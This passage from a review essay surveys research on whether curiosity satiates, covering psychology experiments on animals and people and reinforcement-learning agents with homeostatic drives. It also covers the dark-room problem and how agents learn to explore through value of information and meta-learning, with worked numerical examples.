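Autonomy shows a similar pattern. People who were paid for something they already enjoyed were less interested in it after the payments stopped than before they started. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in 1999 and found this effect for all tangible rewards that depended on doing the task. Eisenberger and Cameron had called the effect largely a myth in an earlier analysis, which Deci and Ryan consider fatally flawed. Deci and Ryan also report that threats, deadlines and surveillance reduced interest,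 while letting people choose what to do increased it.

The needs sometimes behave like deficits. Lonely people look for company, and people who feel controlled look for freedom. Deci and Ryan interpret an unusually strong desire for control as a sign of past frustration, much as a craving for food may follow a period without it. But people whose needs go unmet for long enough may also give up or find a substitute, whereas a starving person thinks of little except food.

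These experiments are good evidence that satisfying a psychological need doesn't stop people doing the activity that satisfies it. They are much weaker evidence about how long interest lasts, because most compared people's interest under different conditions. A person who likes puzzles more after praise may still tire of them by evening.

### Loewenstein: a question and its answer

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, returned to the idea of a lack, describing curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in their knowledge or understanding. A listener who can't remember who sang a song feels this deprivation until they get the name, and the feeling can be much stronger than the name's usefulness would justify.

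Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it makes people impulsive, and why the answer often disappoints. Treating curiosity as a deprivation fits all of these. Relief from a deprivation is welcome, but people don't value it for long. The theory also explains why people aren't curious about most of what they don't know. *The demand for and avoidance of information*, which adopts Loewenstein's account, specifies that the relevant gaps in knowledge are particular unanswered questions that have caught someone's attention.

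This is the most plainly satiable of the successors, at least for one question at a time. Whether a curious person ever runs out of questions depends on how many new ones each answer raises. If an answer raises half a new question on average, one question leads to a total of

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2$$

If each answer raises an average of 0.9 new questions, the expected total is ten questions, including the first. If each answer raises an average of one or more, the expected total has no limit, even though every question has a satisfying answer. Loewenstein's theory doesn't specify this average, which presumably differs between song titles and biology.

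People may also want to learn things without feeling a gap in their knowledge. According to Noordewier (2020), how curiosity feels depends on which of two motives is stronger at the time: deprivation, the wish to get rid of uncertainty, or discovery, the wish to find out something new. An answer removes the uncertainty, but it's less clear that it removes the wish to discover.

### Tired of the object, or tired of exploring

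A monkey that stops looking at a toy train may be satiated with the train or with looking in general. To find out which, an experimenter can replace the train with a new object. If the monkey looks at the new object as eagerly as it first looked at the train, it was satiated only with the train.

Satiation with one object is one of the most reliable findings in this research. Pavlov's dogs turned their heads towards any unexpected event, but stopped when Pavlov repeated it at short intervals. The response could return after a day or so, but after several such rounds the event had lost much of its effect. Rats in a new enclosure also roam less over time. They start again when the experimenter takes them out and later puts them back, but they roam less each day.

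Hunger returns because the body uses up food, whereas curiosity about a familiar object returns at least partly because the animal forgets. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues explain in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that forgetting makes a stimulus more novel again. An animal forgets only some of what it has learned, so its curiosity recovers only partly, while its hunger is as strong as ever the next day. The loss of interest also spreads to similar objects and places. Brown cites a 1953 study by Montgomery in which rats that had tired of one set explored similar ones less too.

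Fear can hide the usual decline in interest. Some animals avoid a strange object at first, then explore it more with each encounter as the fear wears off, and only later lose interest.

*'Interest' and 'Pleasure'* (Humphrey, 1972) provides some evidence that the animals are not simply tired of looking. Humphrey let monkeys choose between coloured lights, photographs and films, and found that two independent factors determined their choices. Interest depended mainly on how much information a picture contained, and it faded quickly if the picture stayed the same. Pleasure depended on qualities such as colour and brightness, and it remained stable, although general tiredness with looking should have weakened it too.

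Whether animals tire of exploring as such is much harder to establish. Harlow studied satiation in a second paper on puzzles in 1950. Two monkeys worked on a puzzle with six fastenings, which the experimenter kept resetting for ten hours. Their effort declined over the session, but they were still working at the end. Novelty can't explain their persistence, since the puzzle was the same each time, and White's effectance seems a better explanation. The decline might have come from sore fingers, boredom with this puzzle, or boredom with puzzles in general.

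Butler's monkeys also kept pushing the door open for hours to look out, as Butler and Harlow reported in 1954. According to a caption in a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, the sight of a toy train was a strong incentive and the sight of a bowl of fruit a weaker one. These monkeys come closer to showing an appetite for exploring that doesn't run out. But a laboratory with people and other monkeys in it keeps changing, so they may never have gotten used to the view. A day of looking out of a dull box also doesn't show that the appetite is endless, since a very hungry animal can eat for a long time before it is full.

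Butler's finding that the monkeys pushed more after a longer wait suggests instead that curiosity can be satiated, since a motive that builds up during deprivation should fall when the deprivation ends. That motive would be a need for something to see, no matter what it was. Glanzer's detained rats don't settle whether such a need exists, because a rat that leaves a maze arm after a long stay may be tired only of that arm. A long wait outside the maze made rats less likely to alternate, as expected if their weariness with the arm had worn off.

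An experiment by Berlyne on people comes close to replacing the toy train. The subjects saw pairs of animal drawings for ten seconds each. One side showed the same drawing in every trial, and the other showed a new one. Over ten trials, the subjects spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the new ones. They had plainly tired of the old drawing but not of new drawings. But the session took under five minutes, and the subjects had to look at something. A better test would supply new objects for days, allow subjects to do nothing instead, and measure whether their interest fell with each successive object.

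### Novelty, uncertainty or the rate of learning

Whether curiosity ends also depends on what the curious person seeks. Someone who seeks novelty wants what is unfamiliar, someone who seeks uncertainty wants what is hard to predict, and someone who seeks learning wants their own predictions or skill to improve. A new game satisfies all three motives at first, because it is unfamiliar, unpredictable and easy to get better at. Later, it may satisfy some of them but not others.

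| What there is to watch | Novelty | Uncertainty | Rate of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new game with rules one can learn | high | high | high |
| The same game after mastering it | low | low | none |
| A fair coin after a thousand tosses | low | high | none |
| A screen with a new random pattern each second | high | high | none |

Someone who wants to learn eventually stops watching a coin being flipped or a screen of random static. Someone who wants uncertainty could watch either forever, and someone who wants novelty would give up on the coin but not the screen.

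People appear to seek more than one of these quantities. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that both the progress people expected to make and the novelty of what they would see contributed to their exploration. Modirshanechi and colleagues report in their review that novelty best explains human behaviour in some tasks, while information gain or the rate of learning best explains it in others.

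Some of the behaviour they review looks like curiosity that fails to stop. People searching for a reward kept seeking novelty even when it led them to random events unrelated to the reward, much like the screen in the table. Monkeys kept looking at cues about an upcoming reward after the reward was no longer uncertain. Curiosity that depended only on the rate of learning would have stopped in both cases.

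*Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* offers a reason for the variety. It treats attraction to novelty and attraction to complexity as special cases of a more general account, and its experiments support the prediction that curiosity is malleable. If curiosity adapts to its surroundings, one laboratory task can't show whether it satiates in general.

*Curious Choices* (2025) gives more direct evidence that past exploration matters. It found that when infants explore freely, their history of exploration drives what they sample from one moment to the next. Satiation with particular things would produce this pattern, but so could interest that grows with exploration.

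Several experiments measured how much people and animals will give up for information, which is a separate question from whether their curiosity satiates. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite people who risked a mild electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys that gave up part of a reward to learn early how a gamble had turned out. Raising the chance of punishment made people less willing to seek information, so the motive has limited strength. But it could still last indefinitely. For example, someone who would never risk a shock to learn how a trick works might still watch magic tricks every evening for life.

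Neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex signalled the size of the reward and the amount of information independently of each other. Farther along, neurons in a small region called the lateral habenula combined the two into one value for each option. If information has its own value, a full stomach needn't reduce it, as the experiments with fed rats had suggested seventy years earlier.

In *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues try to combine Loewenstein's older idea of a desire to know with the newer idea of a drive to learn. They treat curiosity as a common currency for exploration, which an animal must balance against needs such as safety and food. On this account, curiosity competes with hunger rather than arising only after hunger ends, which fits Berlyne's observation that a hungry rat may inspect a new place before eating.

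### What Hull's failure leaves open

The fed rats and unrewarded monkeys made it very hard to believe that every motive serves a bodily deficit. Whether their curiosity had a stopping point is a separate question. An animal that explored when its body lacked nothing, then stopped once it found out what it wanted to know, would contradict Hull's theory even though its curiosity was as satiable as hunger.

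White believed that the motive never satiates, but he argued this more from the development of children and animals than from any measurement of satiation. Berlyne and Loewenstein described forms of curiosity that end once a question is answered. The experiments support them for curiosity about single objects, but few measured the appetite for new objects for more than a day in the laboratory. New things may also renew an animal's curiosity before it runs out, so in a changing world it is difficult to tell satiable curiosity from insatiable curiosity by observing behavior.

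## Agents that learn to keep internal variables at a set point

Brown complained that experimenters proposed an exploratory drive only after watching an animal explore. But designers of artificial agents write an agent's drives as a formula before it does anything, so they can give it bodily needs and no curiosity, then see how much it explores.

Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning is a framework for building such agents. It uses Hull's drive reduction as the reward for a modern learning algorithm. Anything that reliably leads to a fall in drive can then gain value through ordinary learning, which is how the framework explains money and other learned reinforcers.

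### Drive as a distance

The agent's internal state $H$ is a list of levels $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as glucose, water and body temperature. Each level has a set point $h_i^*$, and the drive measures how far the whole list is from its set points:

$$D(H) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

The modeller chooses the exponents $n$ and $m$. If both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin prefer $n > m > 1$, which makes the drive rise more and more steeply as the agent gets further from its set points. An outcome that changes the levels by $K$ then earns a reward of

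$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose food is the only need and its set point is 10. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal adds 2 units.

| Food level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | −12 |

The same meal gives a starving agent seven times as much reward as it gives a nearly full agent, and it gives a negative reward to an agent that has already eaten enough.

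Other needs can also reduce the value of the meal. At a food level of 6, the meal is worth 12. If the agent is also 6 units short of water, eating reduces its combined drive only from about 39.4 to 36.2, so the meal is worth about 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments that show the same pattern, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

The curve also makes the agent avoid risk. At a level of 6, a guaranteed 2 units of food earn 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing earns 8 on average. This can discourage exploration, because if an unfamiliar place offers as much food on average as a familiar one, but less reliably, a single visit to the familiar place earns more on average.

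Digestion is too slow to provide the reward at the moment of eating, so the agent estimates a meal's effect from its taste. Keramati and Gutkin apply this to an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water delivered to the mouth, but not for water sent through a tube into the stomach. When the animals got water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, however it was divided between the two. Taste made drinking rewarding, and the water itself ended the thirst. Saccharin, which Hebb had cited as evidence against Hull, is rewarding on this account because its taste makes an animal overestimate how much the saccharin will reduce its hunger.

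Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus $T$ for very tasty food, which the agent gets however full it is. With the squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the size of the meal. For a 2-unit meal and a bonus of 4, the agent behaves as if its set point were 11 instead of 10. The agent eats more than its body needs, but it still stops eventually because the penalty for overshooting keeps growing while the bonus stays the same.

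### Why later rewards must count for less

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set points. To see why, write out the rewards with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

The drive $D_1$ appears twice, once as $-D_1$ and once as $+\gamma D_1$, which together make $-(1-\gamma) D_1$. The same happens to every later drive, so the total is

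$$D_0 - (1 - \gamma)\left( D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots \right)$$

The agent can't change its starting drive, $D_0$, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, it can increase the total only by reducing the sum in brackets, which is the discounted deviation.

If $\gamma$ equals 1, the bracket drops out, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, as in Metoyer's grid worlds. The agent then has no reason to hurry. Suppose three agents start with a drive of 4 and all reach their set point by the third step:

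| What the agent does | Drive after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total reward, $\gamma = 1$ | Total reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits, then eats | 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Gets hungrier, then eats | 9, 9, 0 | 4 | 2.29 |

Without discounting, an agent that nearly starves before it eats earns as much reward as one that eats immediately. Discounting also means an agent loses reward overall if it makes itself hungry in order to be rewarded for eating. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from a drive of 0 to 4 and back earns −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4.

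The theorem specifies what the agent should aim for, but not where to find food in an unfamiliar place.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble with animals that eat or drink before they lack anything. A homeostatic agent can learn to do this because it adds up future rewards as well as the present one. Keramati and Gutkin's main example is an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the rats learned to warm up at the signal. When the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal.

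A simulated agent learned the same response. Warming up early moves its temperature away from the set point for a while but prevents a larger deviation later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to clear an infection sooner.

This is real foresight, but the rats had it only because they had already been cold several times after the signal.

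### What the agent explores by itself

An unmet need can make even a very simple agent try new things. Suppose an agent begins by valuing every action at zero and always picks the action with the highest value. Sitting still makes it hungrier, so the value of sitting still falls below zero and the agent tries something else. Like the woodlouse, it keeps searching, working through its untried actions until one reduces its drive. It then repeats that action and may never find better food nearby.

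Keramati and Gutkin simulated a similar search inside the body. Their agent could raise or lower a single internal level one unit at a time, and started 30 units from its set point without knowing which direction was better. At first it moved at random. Steps away from the set point brought punishment, so the agent became less likely to repeat them and drifted towards the set point. In a million trials it never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the furthest got 61 units away.

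The drive guided this search, but the designers built in the randomness. The agent picked its actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, and the designers set how strongly it favoured them. To measure how much exploration the agent's needs produce by themselves, an experimenter has to reduce that randomness.

### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, trained an agent to keep four internal levels at a set point of 5. The levels all started at 0.5 and fell slightly with every step. The agent's grid world had four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent could move in four directions and see only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. It had one lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn, and the resources never ran out.

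The researchers compared two designs. In one, a single neural network learned to reduce the combined drive from all four needs. In the other, each need had its own smaller network, which learned only from changes in that need's drive. Each of these smaller networks assigned a value to every possible move, and the agent added the four values for each move and took the move with the highest total. The two designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

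Both agents started by moving at random, and the share of random moves then fell to 1%. This took between one step and 10,000 steps, depending on the schedule. An agent makes about 300 random moves in its lifetime on the shortest schedule and about 5,250 on the longest. The agent with a single learner kept its levels closer to their set points when it had a longer random period. The agent with four learners did equally well on every schedule, and on the shortest it matched or beat the best single-learner agents.

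Dulberg and colleagues explain that "exploitation from the perspective of one module is exploration from the perspective of another". Suppose the food network gives a value of 5 to moving left and 1 to moving right, while the water network gives 0 to left and 2 to right. The values add up to 5 for left and 3 for right, so the agent moves left, toward food. This takes it to squares the water network would not have chosen, and that network learns whether there is water there. After the agent has eaten, the food values shrink and the water values determine where it goes, which exposes the food network to new squares.

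The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis, and their comparison doesn't isolate it because the two agents also had different rewards. The single learner's drive combined all four needs, so severe thirst reduced its reward for eating, as in the example above. The separate learners didn't have this interference, so they may have done better partly because each had an easier problem to learn.

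The researchers also chose a discount factor of 0.5 because the single learner performed best with it. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The agent therefore gains almost nothing from learning about distant places, which may be one reason the single learner relied so heavily on random moves.

The same group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to changing environments and again concludes that exploration emerges from competition between needs. Halfway through the 2022 experiment, the researchers had already tested one sudden change by fixing one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four learners were almost unaffected.

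This kind of exploration is limited to places that one of the agent's learners has a reason to visit, plus whatever the agent passes on the way. With four needs whose resources are in four different places, the agent will see much of a small grid. If all four resources were in one place, the learners would rarely favor different moves, and the agent would have little reason to visit the rest of the grid.

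### Finding food in unfamiliar surroundings

Animals drift away from their set points when they do nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, noted that the 2014 theory leaves this drift out, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. They gave their agent a body that constantly uses up its stores, and put it in an enclosed space with hidden resources at fixed points. The agent began without knowing how its body worked or where anything was. By the end of training, it had learned to favour the area around whichever resource it lacked.

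A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), describes the search in more detail. It used two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and an agent that also got tired and had to sleep. At first the agent wandered, and its stores fell to zero and below. An animal would have died, but the simulation let the agent keep learning. After about 3,000 steps neither store dropped below 1 again, and by 14,000 steps the agent was walking more or less directly between the two resources.

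In both versions, the designers built in exploration by making the agent take a random action with a fixed probability at each step. In the 2024 version this probability was 0.3, so nearly a third of the agent's actions were still random long after it had learned where everything was. Neither paper reports a run without random actions, so these experiments can't show how much the agent would have explored from hunger alone.

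| Agent | Random exploration that the designers supplied | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin | chance in every choice, at a rate they set | agents stayed within limits at the other rate they tried |
| Dulberg and colleagues, one learner | all moves at first, falling to 1% | did better with a longer random period |
| Dulberg and colleagues, four learners | the same | almost none |
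| Laurencon and colleagues, 2021 | a fixed share of actions | not tested |
| Laurencon and colleagues, 2024 | 30% of actions throughout | not tested |

Designers can also make exploration depend on an agent's current needs, since a wasted trip is more dangerous for an agent that is nearly out of food than for one with full stores. Andersson, Strandman and Strannegård (2019), in *Exploration strategies for homeostatic agents*, tested two strategies in which simulated animals compared their current internal levels with acceptable ones while exploring. Across a range of environments, these animals did better than ordinary reinforcement learners that ignored their internal levels.

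Homeostatic agents have since moved well beyond grid worlds. Yoshida and colleagues list versions that learn from camera images, control simulated bodies with continuous movements, and run on physical robots. They say that balancing exploration with using what the agent knows is harder for homeostatic agents than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent has several needs at once. After finding water, it has to keep going back to drink while it looks for food. Existing efficient exploration methods are a starting point but would probably need changes, since the reward for the same discovery depends on how hungry or thirsty the agent is.

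### The dark room

An agent that only tries to keep its internal variables at a set point might do best to find a quiet place and never leave. Critics raised this objection, known as the dark-room problem, against the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. According to the theory, living things act to keep surprise low over the long run. Surprise here measures improbability as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of what the animal senses. Nothing improbable happens in a dark, silent room, so an animal that avoids surprise should apparently stay in one.

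The objection also applies to homeostatic agents, because Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive and surprise are the same quantity. They assume that the probability of finding an animal in a given internal state is proportional to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the drive. A state with a drive of 4 is then about 55 times less probable than the set point, and an agent that keeps its drive low stays in probable states.

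Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in a 2012 article written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects, and that its expectations come from its body and evolutionary history as well as from learning. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of five daylight scenes a probability of 0.198, each moment in the dark has a surprise of 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a daylight scene. The dark room never changes, but this animal finds it more surprising than daylight and will leave. The conclusion that an animal minimising surprise will stay in the dark is correct for cave-dwelling species, because they expect darkness.

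Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this reply may explain too much. If a theorist can give an animal whatever expectations fit its behaviour, the theory rules nothing out. Hull's defenders had the same problem when they explained exploration by adding a drive to explore. Friston accepts that the principle is close to a tautology, and compares it to natural selection, which also describes whatever survives. Clark, the philosopher, largely agrees with Friston but thinks it is still an open question how much of a particular mind the principle explains.

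Sun and Firestone raised a new version of the objection, which Seth and colleagues (2020) answered, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since raised it again. A review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers Godfrey-Smith much as Friston answered Thornton, by pointing out that surprise is always relative to a particular model.

The reply to the dark-room problem is easier to test in a homeostatic agent, because its designers have specified its expectations as set points. Suppose the agent is in an empty room and its food level falls by 1 unit an hour from a set point of 10. Its drive, the square of the shortfall, is 1 after one hour, 4 after two and 25 after five. The agent has to leave, and it will leave early if it has learned how quickly it gets hungry. The constantly draining body used by Laurencon and colleagues therefore solves the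 dark-room problem for any recurring need that the room can't meet.

If the room contains plenty of food, the agent eats when its internal variable drops below the set point and otherwise stays where it is. Clark allows that for some creatures the best policy is to find a dark place with plenty of food and remain there. An engineer might be quite happy with such an agent, at least until the food runs out and the agent has no information about where to find more.

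In the free-energy literature, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes why an animal avoids an empty environment from why it actively explores new states, and treats Friston's reply as an answer to the first question. *The Problems with Prediction* also lists the need for an adequate account of exploration as a separate concern from where an animal expects to live.

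The fed rats that learned to open a door in Myers and Miller's experiment are an example of this gap. An agent whose only internal variables were food and water would have received no reward for opening the door, or a slightly negative one if walking used energy. It could learn to look behind doors if doing so had often led to reward later, but its reward gives it no reason to look the first time.

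Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a variable the body regulates, and they name novelty as a reward for which they have no such variable. Yoshida and colleagues suggest supplementing the reward for meeting needs with a curiosity bonus for unexplored states or prediction errors.

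## Exploration as a means to other goals

In the two-room example, an agent with no curiosity bonus still had a reason to open the second door. Exploration was a means to a goal it already had, so its designers didn't need to reward exploration separately. This only works if the agent can estimate what the knowledge is worth, or if training has given it habits of exploring when the knowledge is likely to be useful.

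### What a look is worth

Suppose an agent makes one trip a day to gather food. The near patch always yields 6 units. The agent has never visited the far patch, which either yields 10 units every day or never yields any. It thinks the chance of 10 is 0.4. For now, assume that every extra unit is worth having.

On the last day the agent should go to the near patch, because the far one yields only 4 units on average instead of 6, and the agent would have no time to use what it learned there. With more days left, the agent can use what it learns from one visit to the far patch on every later day. If it finds 10 units it keeps going back, and if it finds nothing it returns to the near patch. Each later day then yields 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 units on average. Compared with always going to the near patch, the agent loses an average of 2 units on the first visit and gains an average of 1.6 on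 each later day.

| Days left | Food from staying near | Food from trying the far patch first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 19.2 | +1.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 72.4 | +12.4 |

The trip is worthwhile if at least three days are left. For an agent that goes on forever, a low discount factor $\gamma$ has much the same effect as having few days left. The trip's later gains add up to $1.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the loss of 2 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.56.

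The 1.6 units are the value of information for one later day. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first published in 1999) gives the general rule. Learning an option's true value helps only if it changes the agent's choice, either because an option that looked inferior beats the favourite or because the favourite is worse than the runner-up. The gain is then the difference in value between the two options, and otherwise it is zero. The agent averages the gain over everything it thinks it might find, adds that average to the option's expected value, and picks the option with the highest sum. As it becomes surer of the values, the added part shrinks towards zero and the agent stops exploring.

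### When the near patch is enough

Now suppose the agent has a satiable need. It needs a certain amount of food each day, and any extra is worthless because food doesn't keep.

| Daily need | Loss on the first visit | Gain on each later day | Days left before the trip is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0 | never |

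A smaller need makes exploring less worthwhile. A lucky trip adds less, because the agent can't use all 10 units, while an unlucky trip still leaves it with nothing to eat. When the near patch covers the whole need, the agent should never go to the far one, even with a thousand days left. If it had time to visit both patches in a day, exploring the far one would neither help nor hurt it.

This assumes the near patch never fails. If it might fail, the far patch becomes useful as a reserve, as room B was in the two-room example.

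An agent that explores only when it expects a higher reward from doing so may never discover a better option. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Each meal there gives a reward of 21, and crossing to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5. There is a 10% chance that the bush is the better food source. The caterpillar checks the bush only if it gives enough weight to future rewards. Otherwise, it keeps eating the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. If the weed provides all the food it needs, it loses nothing by not finding out.

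### Why agents rarely do the full calculation

The patch example is easy because one visit reveals everything. If a patch yields food on some days and not on others, the agent learns a little from each trip, and its best choice depends on its whole record so far. If each trip ends in either food or nothing, 20 trips split between two patches can produce 1,771 different tallies of successes and failures. With ten patches, the number is about 69 billion, and a full calculation has to find the best next trip for each tally.

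Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, treat the agent's history as part of its state, which makes the problem exact but enormous. The Gittins index is an efficient exact method for some bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. For worlds in which actions also change the agent's situation, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) calls the exact solution intractable "even for tiny state spaces". The number of possible states of knowledge can be unlimited, and predicting a single step requires averaging over every world the agent considers possible.

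Researchers therefore use approximations. Dearden and colleagues calculate the value of learning about one action at a time. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this can miss much of what an action might reveal. For example, an agent may learn nothing useful in an empty corridor that leads to a room where it would. Duff's 2003 method, which Amin and colleagues describe, looks further ahead by assuming that small changes in the agent's knowledge change its expected performance only slightly.

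Guez and colleagues wrote a program that samples one possible world from the agent's beliefs, simulates a future in it, and repeats this many times to estimate which action is best. They compared it with a method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states. On a small looping problem, the two earned almost equal total rewards, 388 and 386. In a maze, the sampling method earned 965 and the bonus method 185.

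The bonus was a poor substitute in the maze, but it has practical advantages. The sampling method needs a description of the possible worlds and their probabilities, and it could plan for up to 1.5 seconds before each step in the maze. Common learning algorithms have no such description and, as Lidayan and colleagues note, don't account for the value of information. A designer can approximate that value with a bonus, because unfamiliar places often hold useful information and counting visits is much easier than working out what a visit is worth. The approximation fails when something new isn't useful, such as a screen of random static.

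### Learning to explore from reward alone

An agent can also learn to explore without calculating the value of information. In meta-reinforcement learning, designers train an agent on many related tasks, let it attempt each one several times, and give it a memory of its earlier attempts. If exploring on the first attempt leads to more reward on later ones, training should favour it.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this with an objective they call greedy, because it contains only the task reward and no bonus for exploring. They expected exploration to appear under three conditions:

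- the task repeats, so discoveries stay useful;
- the agent remembers earlier episodes;
- training gives an action credit for reward that arrives in later episodes.

Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model they trained to predict the value of each action. In the first task, it chose between three slot-machine arms, whose chances of paying out changed after 30 pulls on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible value for each arm based on the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest value, scored 0.61. The second task was Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find, where shorter routes earned more. Rentschler and Roberts then removed each condition in turn.

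| Condition removed | Score with three arms | Score on Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repetition: a new task after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory: the shortest one tested | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Credit for later episodes | little change | 0.41 |

Rentschler and Roberts were surprised by the last row, where the agent with three arms kept exploring even when training counted only the immediate reward. They suggest that the model's value estimates shift with the exact contents of its memory and so act like the random draws in Thompson sampling. This is a conjecture. On Frozen Lake, where the agent has to plan several steps ahead, the effect didn't make up for the missing credit for later rewards.

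The other two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the scores measure reward rather than exploration. If the arms change after every pull, exploring can't raise the score, and Thompson sampling did no better than chance in that case either. A low score could mean that the agent had stopped exploring or that it was still exploring without benefit.

The researchers also supplied the early exploration themselves. All the training data came from random actions, and before each test they filled the agent's memory with more random experience. The agent learned to use exploration that was already under way, which is easier than starting it. Even so, in some Frozen Lake trials it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped looking for a shorter route.

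### When training teaches an agent not to explore

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how an agent that gathers its own experience can fail to learn to explore. This happens when exploring loses reward at first and makes up for it only if the agent then reliably uses what it has found, which an untrained agent doesn't do. In the patch example, an agent that tries the far patch and then picks a patch by coin toss gets 49 units on average over ten days, while one that never leaves the near patch gets 60. Training on total reward then discourages exploration, so the agent never gets the practice that would have made exploring worthwhile.

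Norman and Clune first tested this with ten slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. One arm always paid 0.5. The average payoffs of the other nine varied from task to task and centred on zero, but the best of them usually paid well over 0.5. The researchers trained agents on total reward using RL², an established meta-learning method. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull the safe arm every time, earning exactly 50. When the researchers reduced the safe arm's payoff to zero, RL² agents explored and earned 118 on average, more than twice as much, even though no arm paid more than before.

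The researchers' own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to maximize reward in the current episode. The explore policy gets credit only for episodes after which the exploit policy beats its previous best, not for its own reward. Unlike a curiosity bonus, this gives no credit for novelty that doesn't improve the next attempt. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes the agent spends exploring before it switches permanently to exploiting.

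They also tested it on two harder tasks. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a grid of hidden objects worth between −4 and 2. Only a third have positive value, so the first visit to an object loses 1 on average. Going back to the good ones gains an average of one third per episode for each object tried, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can go back more than three times. In Ray Maze, the agent can see three goals but can't tell which are treasures, and each has a 70% chance of being a trap.

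| Method | Ten arms | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |

Perfect play in Ray Maze would earn at most 0.64. The RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every trap. In a version of the treasure rooms where no object had a negative value, all three older methods did reasonably well (7.2 to 9.6, against 11.1 for First-Explore), so the early losses were the main obstacle.

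The HyperX result is the most relevant to the question of bonuses because the method rewards novelty during training, with a bonus that gradually shrinks to zero. In the treasure rooms, its agents moved around more than the other agents, but mostly over squares they had already seen, and they didn't learn to return to the good objects. They learned to stay still as the bonus ran out, and training for ten times as long only delayed this.

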